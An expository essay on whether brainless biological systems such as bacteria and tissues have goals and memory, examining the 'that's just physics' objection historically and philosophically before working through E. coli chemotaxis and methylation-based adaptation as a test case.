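# Goals and memory in biological mechanisms, and the objection that it is just physics

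## What the dispute is about

Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether a living system without a brain, such as a bacterium, a growing tissue or a network of molecules inside a cell, can have goals, remember its past or know anything. Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that physics and chemistry account for what these systems do. But some researchers hold that a cell remembers through its chemistry, just as a person remembers through the chemistry of neurons. Others hold that once the chemistry is fully described, the word "memory" explains nothing more, and that it was only ever a figure of speech.

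An experiment on the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* shows how the disagreement starts. Josiah Kratz, Fangwei Si and colleagues trapped single bacteria in a "mother machine", a chip with channels so narrow that the cells line up in single file. They alternated the fluid around the cells between nutrient-rich and nutrient-poor and measured how fast each cell grew. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain*, cells that had lived through fast nutrient cycles adapted more quickly than cells from slow ones. Proteins that a cell makes under stress also pass to its daughters and granddaughters, which then behave differently because of conditions they never experienced. Kratz said that "the cells remember those experiences". The abstract of the team's preprint, *Power-law memory governs bacterial adaptation and learning in fluctuating environments*,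 uses the slightly more guarded phrase "learning-like behavior".

A listener might reply that the granddaughter cell contains some leftover protein, that the protein affects growth, and that this is chemistry and not memory. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who studies how groups of cells build and repair bodies, has met this objection often enough to answer it on his laboratory's website. Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives it as "That's just chemistry and physics, it's not cognitive". Levin adds that people tend to raise it when researchers have just worked out the mechanism behind some clever cell behaviour. The quoted wording is Levin's, and his critics usually put their case more carefully, but it captures a reaction that many people have.

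The disputed claim is that biological systems have goals and memory, not that they are conscious. In *On Having No Head* (2016), Baluška and Levin reviewed evidence of memory in microbes, plants and ordinary body tissues, and said outright that they did not mean human-type self-awareness or consciousness. Their definition of cognition, which they called "purely functional and minimalist", covers whatever a system does to acquire, store, process and use information. Levin Lab likewise separates having a goal from being able to think about one's goals, and claims only the first for simple systems. Levin says his work mostly leaves consciousness aside, but also that people's reasons for ascribing it to brains are reasons to take it seriously in other parts of the body. The case for goals and memory does not depend on this view about consciousness.

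### The words in everyday use

A *mechanism* is a set of parts whose organised interactions produce some behaviour, like the gears of a clock or the enzymes that copy DNA. A *substrate* is the physical material that supports a capacity, as wax and magnetic tape both do for recorded sound. Much of the dispute is about whether neurons are the only substrate for memory or one of several.

Behaviour is *goal-directed* when it tends towards an end state from many starting points and despite disturbances. In a system that corrects itself through feedback, such as a thermostat, the value it corrects towards is its *set point*. People disagree about what more a goal requires, because a marble in a bowl also comes to rest in the same place wherever it starts. Levin applies an unusually loose standard and grants even a bowling ball a minimal goal, because someone building a roller coaster has to engineer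 a way to get the car up the hill, but the car rolls down by itself. This is far from the ordinary use of "goal", and one can agree that cells have goals without accepting it.

A *trace* is any lasting physical change left by a past event. In most of the argument, a *memory* is a trace that the system itself uses to guide what it does later. A footprint in mud is not a memory in this sense, because a hunter may use it but the mud does not. Some researchers use the word more loosely. Sam Gershman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine (*What Can a Cell Remember?*, 2025) that a footprint is a memory too. Baluška and Levin use a stricter definition, in which the change must be inside the system, be specific to the stimulus and alter how the system responds in future.

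*Knowing* is the hardest of these words to define. In everyday speech, a creature knows something when it is right about it and can act on it. The geneticist Barbara McClintock brought the word into use for cells in her 1983 Nobel lecture, when she asked, "What does a cell know of itself?" She had watched plant cells adjust to unexpected stress in ways she could not explain, and she left the question for later biologists to answer.

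An *agent* is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals of its own. Most of the dispute is about what makes a goal the system's own. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, in an interview with Quanta Magazine (2026), defined agency as the capacity to act in the world for reasons of one's own. Levin's definition is broader: an agent takes measurements, compares them with a set point and tries to reduce the difference. A household thermostat seems to meet Levin's definition but not Mitchell's, because its owner chooses the temperature it maintains. Later sections test stricter definitions of these terms.

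### Vitalism

*Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down* (Levin and Watson, 2025) describes a recurring debate between mechanists and organicists, who doubt that an account of the parts can explain the whole organism. One episode in that debate explains why biologists are still wary of the word "goal".

In 1888 the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux killed one cell of a two-celled frog embryo with a hot needle, and the surviving cell grew into something like half an embryo. This is what one would expect if the embryo were a machine with its parts already assigned. Three years later Hans Driesch tried a similar experiment on sea urchins, but shook the two cells apart instead of killing one. Each cell grew into a complete but smaller larva. Driesch could not see how any machine could reach its normal form from half its normal material. He concluded that something other than a mechanism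 must be steering development, and he named it *entelechy*, a term from Aristotle. He held that entelechy had no mass or location in space, and that it directed matter towards the finished form. The view that life needs a non-physical factor of this kind is called *vitalism*.

Biologists gave up entelechy because it explained nothing in particular and because they kept finding physical explanations. No one could measure entelechy, and a vitalist could invoke it after the fact whatever the embryo did. Roux's result differed from Driesch's partly because Roux had left the dead cell attached. When J. F. McClendon removed one of the two cells of a frog embryo altogether in 1910, the other could form a whole embryo. Later embryologists found that cells exchange signals and take up their roles partly in response to their neighbours, so a cell without its neighbour develops differently for ordinary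 physical reasons.

Driesch was still right that embryos can reach a normal end from abnormal beginnings. His mistake was to assume that purposeful behaviour and mechanism exclude each other, so that evidence for one counted against the other. People who now answer "that's just chemistry" often share this assumption when they infer from the mechanism that there was no purpose.

### Loeb, Jennings and the single cell

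Neither side in the next dispute was vitalist. Jacques Loeb, a German-born American physiologist, explained the movements of simple animals as *tropisms*, a concept he took from botany. A plant turns its leaves until light falls on them evenly, and Loeb thought many animals did much the same. In his account, when light, gravity, a current or a chemical gradient acts more strongly on one side of the body, the imbalance forces the animal to turn.

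Loeb's best-known case was the young caterpillar of the brown-tail moth, which climbs in spring to the tips of branches, where the first leaves open, as if searching for food. When Loeb put hungry caterpillars in a glass tube with leaves at the dark end, they crowded towards the light and starved. This is good evidence against one particular goal, finding food. In *The Mechanistic Conception of Life* (1912), Loeb hoped to explain human instincts and the will in the same way, which makes him more consistent than a critic who explains away goals in bacteria but not in brains.

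Herbert Spencer Jennings, an American zoologist who watched single-celled organisms for hours, reached a different view. In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), he described a large amoeba that swallowed a piece of another amoeba. The piece slipped out, and the amoeba reversed course, caught it and swallowed it again, then lost it for good. Jennings wrote that if amoebae were large enough to be part of daily life, people would attribute hunger and desire to them on the same grounds as they do to dogs. Speaking of a dog's wants helps us predict what it will do, and he thought the same would be true of the amoeba. He did not claim that observation could prove that the amoeba feels anything.

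Jennings believed in physical causes as much as Loeb did. According to *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, he looked for mechanistic explanations of behaviour and thought that the mechanisms in animals were elaborations of ones already present in simpler organisms. He disagreed with Loeb about what the mechanisms did. Loeb's school usually conceived of a tropism as an unlearned link between a stimulus and a response, but Jennings thought he had seen that link change with experience.

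Jennings tested *Stentor roeselii*, a trumpet-shaped cell that anchors itself in ponds and sweeps in food with hairlike cilia. He squirted an irritating red dye at it. The cell first bent away, then reversed its cilia to drive the water off, and finally contracted into its holdfast. When it came out again after about half a minute and met the same dye, it skipped the early steps and contracted at once. After several rounds it let go and swam off. Since the dye was the same each time, something inside the cell must have changed, and Jennings took care to rule out fatigue. The result shows only a short-lived internal change that makes the response more effective, and a defender of tropisms could accommodate it by adding an internal state to the theory.

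Few biologists in the next generation took even that much from Jennings's work. In 1967 two researchers reported that they could not reproduce the behaviour, but they had used a different species of *Stentor*. According to Quanta Magazine, the mathematician and systems biologist Jeremy Gunawardena noticed the error decades later and persuaded two younger colleagues to repeat the experiment on the right species. Their 2019 paper supported Jennings's findings.

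In 1952 the psychologist Beatrice Gelber reported that she had trained *Paramecium*, a single-celled swimmer, to approach a bare wire. She repeatedly dipped a wire coated with bacteria, its food, into the culture, and then tested the cells with a clean wire. More of the trained cells clung to it than before training. Untrained cells showed no such increase, and neither did cells that had met the wire only without food. Donald Jensen objected in 1957 that the training had changed the culture rather than the cells, because bacteria had come off the wire and the cells were gathering where the food was. Gelber replied that she stirred the fluid between trials, and that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she had. The following year another pair of researchers stirred vigorously after the last training trial and the effect vanished, which they took as support for Jensen. *Reconsidering the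 evidence for learning in single cells* suggests instead that the stirring broke the association by spreading food everywhere, and concludes that Gelber's demonstration was convincing. That conclusion seems a little strong, because the stirring result fits both accounts.

Jensen also objected to Gelber's applying ideas like reinforcement to protozoa at all, because he thought this overestimated what such an organism could sense and do. A better control experiment can show whether leftover bacteria drew the cells to the wire, but it is much less clear what experiment would show that a cell is the kind of thing that can't learn. Arguments about cells have tended to shift from the first question to the second.

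### The question returns

Behaviourism, which dominated psychology in the middle of the twentieth century, avoided talk of inner states even in people. Cognitive science then brought back goals, beliefs and memory, while engineers in the new field of cybernetics were already building machines that corrected themselves towards a target. Most biologists accepted this change only for animals with brains. The usual view, according to Scientific American, was that behaviour without neurons was merely a kind of reflex.

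The *basal cognition* research programme challenges this view by looking for simple forms of memory, learning and decision-making in organisms and cells without brains. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, contrast its method with that of philosophers, who tend to define cognition first and then ask which organisms qualify. Researchers in basal cognition start with a list of capacities, including memory, learning, decision-making and anticipation, and ask how far back in evolution each one goes and what mechanism produces it. The philosopher Pamela Lyon did much to shape the approach, and a double special issue of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* gathered its results in 2021.

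Experiments since then have examined the mechanisms more closely. Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024), in *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, gave cultured human cells pulses of a chemical and found that spacing the pulses activated a reporter gene more strongly and for longer, much as spacing out study helps people remember. They called the gene's activity "a proxy for memory". Wallace Marshall's group in San Francisco has studied how a *Stentor* learns to ignore harmless knocks, and Wojciechowska (2026), in *Pamięć bez mózgu i neuronów*, reports that the cell does so through biochemical pathways also known from the human nervous system.

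Sceptics have raised several objections besides "just physics". Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims cite critics who see no firm evidence that "learning" in a plant or microbe resembles what cognitive scientists study under that name. The philosopher Carrie Figdor objects that a feedback model may fit both a bacterium and an animal while leaving out how the two are related, in evolution or in concept. Others define cognition by a special kind of mental representation, which excludes bacteria from the start. More data seems likely to resolve only the first of these objections.

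Shortly before the special issue, Levin and Dennett (2020) published *Cognition all the way down*, the programme's best-known popular statement. They urged biologists to treat cells, tissues and organisms as agents with agendas, "even if unthinking ones". Daniel Dennett, a philosopher, had long defended the *intentional stance*, his name for predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Levin and Dennett argued that a sensible caution about purposes had become too restrictive. Biologists, they said, would deny that cells were "really" figuring out where they were, even when thinking of them that way led to insights.

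In a passage reproduced by Mind Matters (2020), the essay limits a single cell's goals to roughly the size of one cell, with little memory or anticipation behind them, and attributes larger goals to cells joined in networks. The essay also had a practical aim. *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020), a short notice of the essay, highlights its warning that bioengineers who treat cells as "dumb bricks" will fail to coax them into working organs.

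This is close to what Jennings had said about the amoeba, and a critic can make the same objection to both, agreeing that talk of goals helps a laboratory choose its next experiment but denying that the cell has any. Levin answers that there is no further fact about whether it does, because he regards every scientific concept as a metaphor, to be kept as long as it improves prediction and control. That answer won't satisfy readers who think a description can be useful and still be false.

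## How the objection works and where it fails

"That's just physics" is short for an argument that people rarely write out. Take the bacteria that behave differently because of stress proteins inherited from a grandmother cell. Applied to them, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A physical mechanism fully produces the behaviour.
2. Whatever a physical mechanism fully produces is not real goal pursuit or real memory.
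3. So the behaviour is neither goal pursuit nor memory.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Hardly anybody in this dispute rejects premise 1. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) defend the use of mental language for cells and tissues, but they agree that some physical mechanism is guaranteed to underlie any goal-directed activity, whether in humans, tissues or ant colonies. The disagreement is about premise 2, which people raising the objection usually express with the word "just".

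### The parity argument

Premise 2 applies to people as well as bacteria. Suppose a woman remembers a phone number because certain connections between her neurons (synapses) changed when she learned it. A physical mechanism fully produces her remembering, so premise 2 implies that she does not really remember the number. But she does, so premise 2 is false. This is the *parity argument*: brains are physical too, so having a physical mechanism cannot by itself rule out goals or memory. Levin and Resnik use it against the complaint that growing tissues merely follow the rules of chemistry. They reply that all cognitive systems "exhibit chemistry, not magic" when one looks closely enough.

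A critic could accept the consequence and say that nobody remembers anything, but would still need a word for the difference between someone who can recall the number and someone with amnesia. Both people are wholly physical, so the difference between them is physical, and "memory" is the ordinary name for what the first has. The critic's other option is to deny premise 1 for people and hold that human memory involves something beyond the brain. That position is consistent, but few biologists who say "just physics" would want to defend it.

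The parity argument succeeds because premise 2 is so general that it covers synapses and stress proteins alike. A critic can replace it with a narrower premise that applies to the cell but not to the brain, and many probably already have one in mind. They might mean that real minds need a non-physical ingredient, that science should prefer the simpler description, that talk of memory adds nothing once biologists know the chemistry, that the same reasoning would give goals to everything, or that a cell has the wrong kind of mechanism. The parity argument refutes the claim about a non-physical ingredient. The other objections survive, but the one about memory applies only to particular cells, not as a general principle.

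### A non-physical ingredient

According to Levin Lab, many people are "still expecting some sort of magic underneath", which a clear explanation then dispels. Whether this is true of the critics is a question for psychology. But anyone who thinks that brains are physical cannot consistently demand a non-physical ingredient, because they already accept that human minds work without one.

Masi (2022), in *Vitalism and cognition in a conscious universe*, argues that biologists have ignored vitalism rather than disproved it, and asks why living things act as if they had aims if they consist of aimless molecules. Masi does not endorse vitalism and claims only that modern science cannot rule it out. That may be true, but science also cannot rule out any other hypothesis that makes no specific predictions, and a gap in developmental biology is not evidence for any particular explanation.

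Even if the ingredient exists, finding a mechanism in a bacterium would not show that the bacterium lacks it. Neuroscientists have found many of the mechanisms behind human memory, and people who believe in souls do not conclude from this that humans lack souls. A vitalist like Driesch would also deny that a cell is just physics.

### The simpler description and Morgan's canon

A more cautious critic says that chemistry and memory both explain the behaviour, and that scientists should choose the simpler explanation. Such critics usually cite *Morgan's canon*, a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). Morgan wrote that "in no case may we interpret an action as the outcome" of "a higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the outcome of one "which stands lower in the psychological scale".

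Morgan worried that people read too much into clever animals. His dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), the dog first lifted the latch by accident and only later learned to do it, but an admirer might have credited it with understanding how latches work.

Both of these explanations are psychological. Morgan ranked trial-and-error learning below reasoning, and chemistry was not on his scale. A description of the dog's neurons would explain how it learned by trial and error, so it would not compete with the claim that it learned that way. If chemistry were the lowest level on the scale, the canon would rule out psychological explanations of people too, since a chemical explanation is always available in principle. So the canon does not support inferring "this is not memory" from "chemistry explains this". It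 is more useful in a case like Gelber's *Paramecium*, where learning and simple attraction to leftover food were rival explanations that predicted different results.

Morgan also did not think that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. "The simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth," he wrote, pointing out that a sudden crack in the earth would be a simpler explanation of the Colorado canyon than ages of erosion by a river. He also admitted that it often seems simpler to explain an animal's behaviour by reason than by a complicated history of practical experience. But according to Thomas (2019), in *Morgan's Canon*, psychologists have mistaken the canon for a rule of simplicity since at least 1896. Thomas reviewed 32 history-of-psychology textbooks published between 1991 and 2005 and found that 18 contained this mistake.

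Morgan's actual reason came from evolution. Higher faculties evolve out of lower ones, so a given animal may not have evolved the higher ones yet, and a scientist should not assume it has them without good reason. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, think this argument is better than most philosophers have allowed, though they do not go on to defend the canon itself. The argument assumes that an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If both assumptions are right, a behaviour that the lower faculty already produces gives no reason to think the higher one evolved.

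Other philosophers want to abandon Morgan's canon. In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick argues that when data do not decide between a sophisticated process and a basic one, researchers can simply say so. Choosing the basic one by default makes them less likely to credit an animal with too much, but more likely to credit it with too little. Fitzpatrick also argues that simplicity can be measured in several ways. If chimpanzees share a sophisticated human ability, their minds are more complicated than if they lacked it, but the ability had to evolve only once, in a common ancestor. OECS suggests keeping the canon for a limited use: where researchers already know that a species learns by association, they should rule out that explanation before inferring a more sophisticated process.

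Parity does not answer one reasonable point. No one can predict a person's week from her synapses, so it helps to know about her plans and memories. A bacterium may be simple enough to predict from a few chemical equations. A critic can then accept that humans have memory and still think the word "memory" is unnecessary for the bacterium.

### Whether the mental description adds anything

Some critics go further and say that "memory" has nothing left to explain once biologists know the mechanism. This also fails as a general principle, because by the same reasoning a complete neuroscience would make the concept of human memory redundant. The objection is reasonable when made about a particular cell, and answering it then requires naming something that the mental description contributes.

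Levin answers that describing mechanisms in terms of goals and memory helps researchers discover and control things. Levin Lab compares the critic to someone who watches a programmer and attends only to the mechanics of the keys, which is no help in learning to program. The lab's example is its work on tissue growth, in which researchers manipulate ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane. Many different channels and ions produce the same effect, as long as they bring the membrane to the right voltage. Someone who knew only the chemistry of one channel would not know which others to try. Levin and Resnik add that a molecular story is easy to tell after a discovery, but that the known properties of genes and proteins had not been enough to lead anyone to the discoveries they describe.

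This is a good argument for describing living systems at a higher level than molecules, but a weaker one for describing them in mental terms, because voltage is a physical quantity. Levin Lab also cites the laws of gases, which physicists might have missed if they had tried to track every molecule, but using those laws doesn't require attributing goals to a gas. To justify the word "goal", Levin needs results that he would not have reached by thinking in terms of voltage and feedback. He says he has them, since rival views did not lead to the experiments that his group went on to do. That is some evidence that the idea is productive, though a mistaken idea can also lead to a good experiment.

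Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, accept that physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything in biology, but still see a use for goals. A full mechanistic account of the heart would fill a book with fluid dynamics and the biochemistry of muscle, whereas "the heart is for pumping blood" is enough for many purposes. A description that mentions a purpose is sometimes simpler, but it can also mislead. Biologists once believed that a worker bee's role was to serve the queen and raise her offspring, which hid how much the workers collectively control her.

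Bourrat and Barron think the heart is unlikely to have goals of its own. So on their account, an explanation that mentions a goal can be useful even where there is no goal. It is a separate question whether a cell's memory could cause anything that its molecules do not.

### Goals everywhere

Another possible objection is that this reasoning could extend goals to everything. If being physical does not rule out having goals, it does not rule them out for a river or a falling stone, and a word that applies to everything is useless for telling things apart. Parity makes this worry worse because it removes one reason to deny that something has goals without supplying another.

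Levin's published answers do not quite agree. Levin Lab grants a minimal goal to a bowling ball, which only follows an energy gradient. Levin and Resnik set a higher standard, in which even the lowest forms of goal pursuit and intelligence involve persistence (continuing towards an end despite difficulties) and plasticity (which includes being able to reach that end from different starting points). They say that a thermostat has these qualities and a chunk of granite does not, and they reject panpsychism, the view that all matter has some degree of mind. But a round piece of granite rolls down a slope just as a bowling ball does, so the two standards give different answers about much the same object.

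The objection stands until someone states a criterion that includes cells and excludes rolling stones, and gives a reason for it other than wanting that result. Later sections examine candidates from theories of feedback and theories of memory.

### The wrong kind of mechanism

A critic can fully accept the parity argument and still object that, although minds are physical, not every physical mechanism makes a mind, and a cell may lack whatever matters about a brain.

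Morgan illustrated the problem with an imaginary chronometer that can think and take other timepieces apart. When it finds works like its own, it infers a psychology like its own. Then it opens a kitchen clock, which runs on weights and a pendulum instead of a spring and a balance wheel, and declines to give an opinion. Morgan thought that people should likewise suspend judgement about insects and simpler animals. That is less than the critic wants, because an unfamiliar mechanism weakens the analogy with human beings but does not show that there is no mind.

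To get further, the critic has to say which feature of brains matters. If it is the components, Levin and Resnik reply that ion channels, electrical synapses and neurotransmitters are all much older than brains, and that bacteria living together in films already use such parts for brain-like signalling. This is a good answer to someone who thinks that only neurons have the right ingredients, but not to someone who thinks that the organisation matters. The same parts can make very different machines, as switches and copper wire do in a doorbell and a computer.

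Bourrat and Barron propose an organisational feature, the ability to keep oneself going. Their test is to imagine taking a thing out of its place, putting it elsewhere in its normal environment and asking whether it could maintain itself and reproduce. A free-living cell, most whole organisms and a honey bee colony could. A gene could not, because it depends on the cell's copying machinery. Most tissues also fail, since a skin graft, for example, dies unless it connects to a blood supply. Passing the test makes something only a candidate for having goals, and they admit that the choice of environment is partly arbitrary.

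The test does not separate neurons from everything else, since a bacterium passes and a long motor neuron fails. A human brain, like most organs, would presumably fail too, and its goals would then be better ascribed to the whole person. By this standard, the objection has some force against Levin's claims about tissues and very little against what Jennings said about *Stentor*.

### From egg to adult

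Levin also argues against drawing a boundary between real goals and mere chemistry. Every adult human was once a fertilised egg. If the egg had goals, then a small bag of chemical networks can have goals. If it had none, the critic must explain when they appeared, and development is so gradual that there seems to be no good place to draw the line. The same reasoning applies to evolution, with a microbe in place of the egg. Engineers could also build hybrids that fall between any two cases a critic separates. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin asks at what stage of a smooth process biochemistry is supposed to become the workings of a purposeful mind. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he calls it "hopeless to look for a clear bright line" between true cognition and "just physics".

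This *continuity argument* has the same structure as an ancient puzzle about baldness. Plucking one hair never makes a man bald, so it seems to follow that one could pluck every hair without making him bald, which is absurd. The boundary is vague, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not. In the same way, there may be no first moment at which an embryo has goals, even though the adult has them and the egg does not.

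The argument also works in reverse. Someone who assumes that an egg has no goals can point out that no single step of development adds them, and conclude that adults have none either. Since the same reasoning leads to opposite conclusions depending on the starting assumption, it can't establish whether the egg has goals.

Levin could reply that he is asking how much of a capacity each system has, and that a small amount is still more than zero. But a gradual process can begin at zero. An embryo's heart forms by small steps from an egg that had no heartbeat. Some people in Morgan's day argued similarly that if higher animals have a faculty, lower ones must have the germ of it. Morgan answered that this follows only if higher faculties cannot evolve out of lower ones. If they can, an animal may have the precursor without the faculty itself.

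Bongard and Levin (2023), in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, come close to accepting this for the egg. They describe an unfertilised human egg as mostly suited to the "chemistry and physics" lens, and say that it eventually becomes a being who requires psychological lenses. Continuity is a strong reason to expect borderline cases and to distrust any theory on which goals appear all at once, but it doesn't help us decide which side of the borderline a bacterium is on.

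### What parity does not prove

The parity argument shows that "it does not remember" does not follow from "it has a mechanism", but it gives no reason to think that a particular system does remember. A brick is as physical as a brain, and nobody thinks that this gives it a memory. Levin and Resnik agree, and say that mental terms can be "neither ruled out nor claimed" in a particular case without experimental support.

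Levin Lab puts the burden on sceptics to state the necessary and sufficient conditions for calling something cognitive. But Levin and Resnik say that goal-directedness has no such conditions, only a list of characteristics that tend to go together. If so, sceptics can't reasonably be expected to supply them. It would be fairer to ask both sides what result would change their minds.

Even a successful experiment may not settle whether a behaviour is cognitive. In *The Principle of Dynamic Holism*, a paper sympathetic to research on basal cognition, Sims (2023) imagines a plant that detects a chemical in the soil from worms that prey on its enemies. If the plant then produces more defence hormones before any enemy attacks, the result supports the claim that it anticipates attack. Sims notes that calling this behaviour cognitive would take a further, theoretical step. Levin and Resnik would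 take that step as soon as the cognitive description led to new discoveries, whereas Bourrat and Barron's example of the heart suggests that a description can be fruitful without being literally true.

The bacteria with inherited stress proteins are like the plant in this respect. The fact that neurons are chemical too answers the "just chemistry" objection, but it does not make the leftover protein a memory. For that, a biologist would have to show that the cell uses the protein to guide its response to new conditions, and is not simply slowed down or sped up by it.

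## A worked case: how a bacterium climbs a chemical gradient

Biologists can follow from start to finish how *E. coli* uses one trace, the methyl groups (each a carbon atom with three hydrogens) on proteins in its membrane. This trace helps the cell swim towards food, a behaviour called *chemotaxis*. Biologists know the proteins involved, have equations for how these affect one another, and have deleted them to see what the cell can no longer do. This makes chemotaxis a good test of words like "remembers", "compares" and "seeks", because the words can't be standing in for a large unknown part of the mechanism. It is also a favourite example of people who think cells have goals. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Conversation 2 between Gunnar Babcock, Daniel McShea, Mark Solms, and Michael Levin*, Babcock called it an "emblematic instance of goal-directedness".

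### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* is a rod about two thousandths of a millimetre long. A rotary motor turns each of its five to eight flagella, which are long helical filaments. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forward in a *run* of about one second. When motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell *tumbles* for about a tenth of a second, which leaves it pointing in a random new direction.

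In uniform fluid this produces a random walk. *Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli Studied Using Iontophoretic Stimulation* (Segall, 1985) describes how the walk changes in a gradient of an *attractant*, a substance such as the amino acid aspartate that the cells gather around. Runs that happen to go up the gradient last longer, while runs that go down it keep their usual length. The cell drifts up the gradient just by delaying its next tumble while the concentration is rising, without ever steering towards the source.

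### From receptor to motor

Receptors span the cell's membrane. Attractant binds to the outside end, and the inside end holds an enzyme called CheA. When CheA is active, it passes phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY. CheY carrying a phosphate diffuses to the motors and makes them turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphate, so the signal soon fades unless CheA renews it.

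When attractant binds to the receptor, CheA becomes less active. CheY then carries less phosphate, so the cell tumbles less often and its runs are longer. Segall found that the motor responds about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after attractant arrives.

In a rich broth, a cell with only these parts would keep its CheA switched off and run on in whatever direction it was facing. The chain from receptor to motor responds to how much attractant there is, but to climb a gradient the cell needs to respond to whether the amount is increasing.

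### Why the cell compares over time

A bacterium can detect a chemical gradient by comparing the concentration now with the concentration a little earlier as it swims. This needs some record of the earlier concentration, and Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, says that the cells "rely on memory". A larger animal might instead compare the concentrations at its two ends. Endres says a swimming bacterium is too small for this, because random jostling by the water turns it round before it could measure such a slight difference reliably. A moving cell also meets more molecules at its front, so a front-to-back comparison would favour whichever direction it was already swimming.

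Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, tested this on *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*. They quickly moved bacteria from one uniform concentration of attractant to another. There was no gradient after the change, so a cell comparing its front with its back would have found no difference. But the cells tumbled after a sudden decrease and swam unusually smoothly after a sudden increase. Cells in the same fluid could therefore behave differently depending on what fluid they had been in before.

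Small size does not force every bacterium to work this way. *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* reports that some bacteria crawling on surfaces detect differences across their own length. Biologists therefore have to show for each species that the record exists, and in *E. coli* they have located it.

### The record in the methyl groups

Each receptor has four or five sites that can carry a methyl group. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups and the enzyme CheB removes them. Methyl groups make CheA more active, while attractant makes it less active. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues explain in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* (2014) that CheR acts preferentially on inactive receptors and CheB on active ones. When attractant lowers the activity, methyl groups therefore build up until the activity recovers. When the attractant goes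 away, the activity overshoots and CheB removes the extra methyl groups.

A simplified version of this feedback fits on one line:

dm/dt = k(a₀ − a)

Here *m* is the amount of methylation, *a* is the activity of the receptors with their CheA, and *a₀* is the set point for *a*. The left-hand side is the rate at which methylation changes, and *k* sets the speed of the correction. Methylation rises while activity is below the set point, falls while it is above, and stops changing only when the two are equal.

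For example, suppose that activity is a = 0.5 + m − c, where *c* is the concentration of attractant, and let a₀ = 0.5 and k = 0.5 per second. (The numbers are made up for easy arithmetic, and the units are arbitrary.) The cell starts with no attractant and no methylation, so its activity is at the set point. Then *c* jumps to 0.3 and stays there.

| Time after the jump | Methylation *m* | Activity *a* | Shortfall *a₀ − a* |
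|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 seconds | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| 4 seconds | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 10 seconds | 0.30 | 0.50 | less than 0.01 |

Activity and the rate of tumbling return to their starting values, but methylation has risen from 0 to 0.3, which equals the new concentration. A biologist could tell from *m* what concentration the cell had been living in, even though its behaviour had returned to normal.

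The record is also what makes the comparison possible. In this example the shortfall a₀ − a always equals c − m, the present concentration minus the recorded one. Suppose the cell swims steadily up a gradient, so that *c* rises by 0.05 every second. Methylation rises too, but once it has settled into step it stays two seconds behind, so that *m* always equals what *c* was two seconds ago. Activity then sits at 0.4 and the cell tumbles less than usual. If the cell swims down the same gradient, activity sits at 0.6. (Real cells don't lengthen and shorten their runs as evenly as this.)

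Real receptors also respond to relative changes over a wide range of concentrations, so a rise from 100 to 110 units has about the same effect as one from 200 to 220.

Engineers call this kind of rule *integral feedback* because the correction *m* is the running total, or integral, of all past errors. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* points out that such a circuit is a differentiator, a device whose output follows the rate of change of its input. The same process therefore lets the bacterium get used to a constant concentration and detect a changing one.

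### What brief pulses revealed

Segall attached *E. coli* cells to glass by a single flagellum, so the motor spun the cell's body and an observer could see its direction. A current through a very fine pipette then released a brief pulse of attractant. The share of time the motor turned counterclockwise, the running direction, rose quickly to a peak, fell below its normal level, and returned to normal within five seconds.

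The simplified rule predicts the dip. If *c* rises to 0.3 for one second and then returns to zero, methylation reaches about 0.12 by the end of the pulse. The methyl groups remain after the attractant has gone, so activity jumps to 0.62 and the cell is more likely to tumble than before the pulse. Conditions are now worse than they were during the pulse, and for a few seconds the cell behaves accordingly.

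Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, compared bacteria's responses to pulses, sudden steps, steady increases and waves in chemical concentration. After they allowed for a threshold, one description fitted all the responses. The cell compares concentrations over about the past four seconds, giving a positive weight to the most recent second and a negative weight to the three seconds before it, and responds to the difference.

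Mutants without working CheR and CheB weighted the past second much as normal cells do, but made no short-term comparison with what came earlier. After a small step in concentration, they failed to adapt for as long as 12 seconds. The response of mutants without working CheZ drew on at least the past 40 seconds. That is probably too long to be useful to a cell that changes direction about once a second, because most of that record would come from earlier runs.

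Later groups measured CheA's activity directly, using fluorescent labels on CheY and CheZ, and found that it took about 7 to 10 seconds to adapt to small changes. That is longer than the four seconds Segall and his colleagues found, but they were watching the motor rather than the enzyme. The memory lasts for seconds by either measure, so Levin's remark on the podcast that it covers "about 20 minutes" seems to have been a slip of the tongue.

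### Exact adaptation

In the worked example, activity returns exactly to its set point whatever the new concentration is. Earlier models produced this exact adaptation only if the reaction rates had just the right values. Because the number of protein molecules varies a lot from one cell to the next, it was not obvious that a real cell could adapt exactly.

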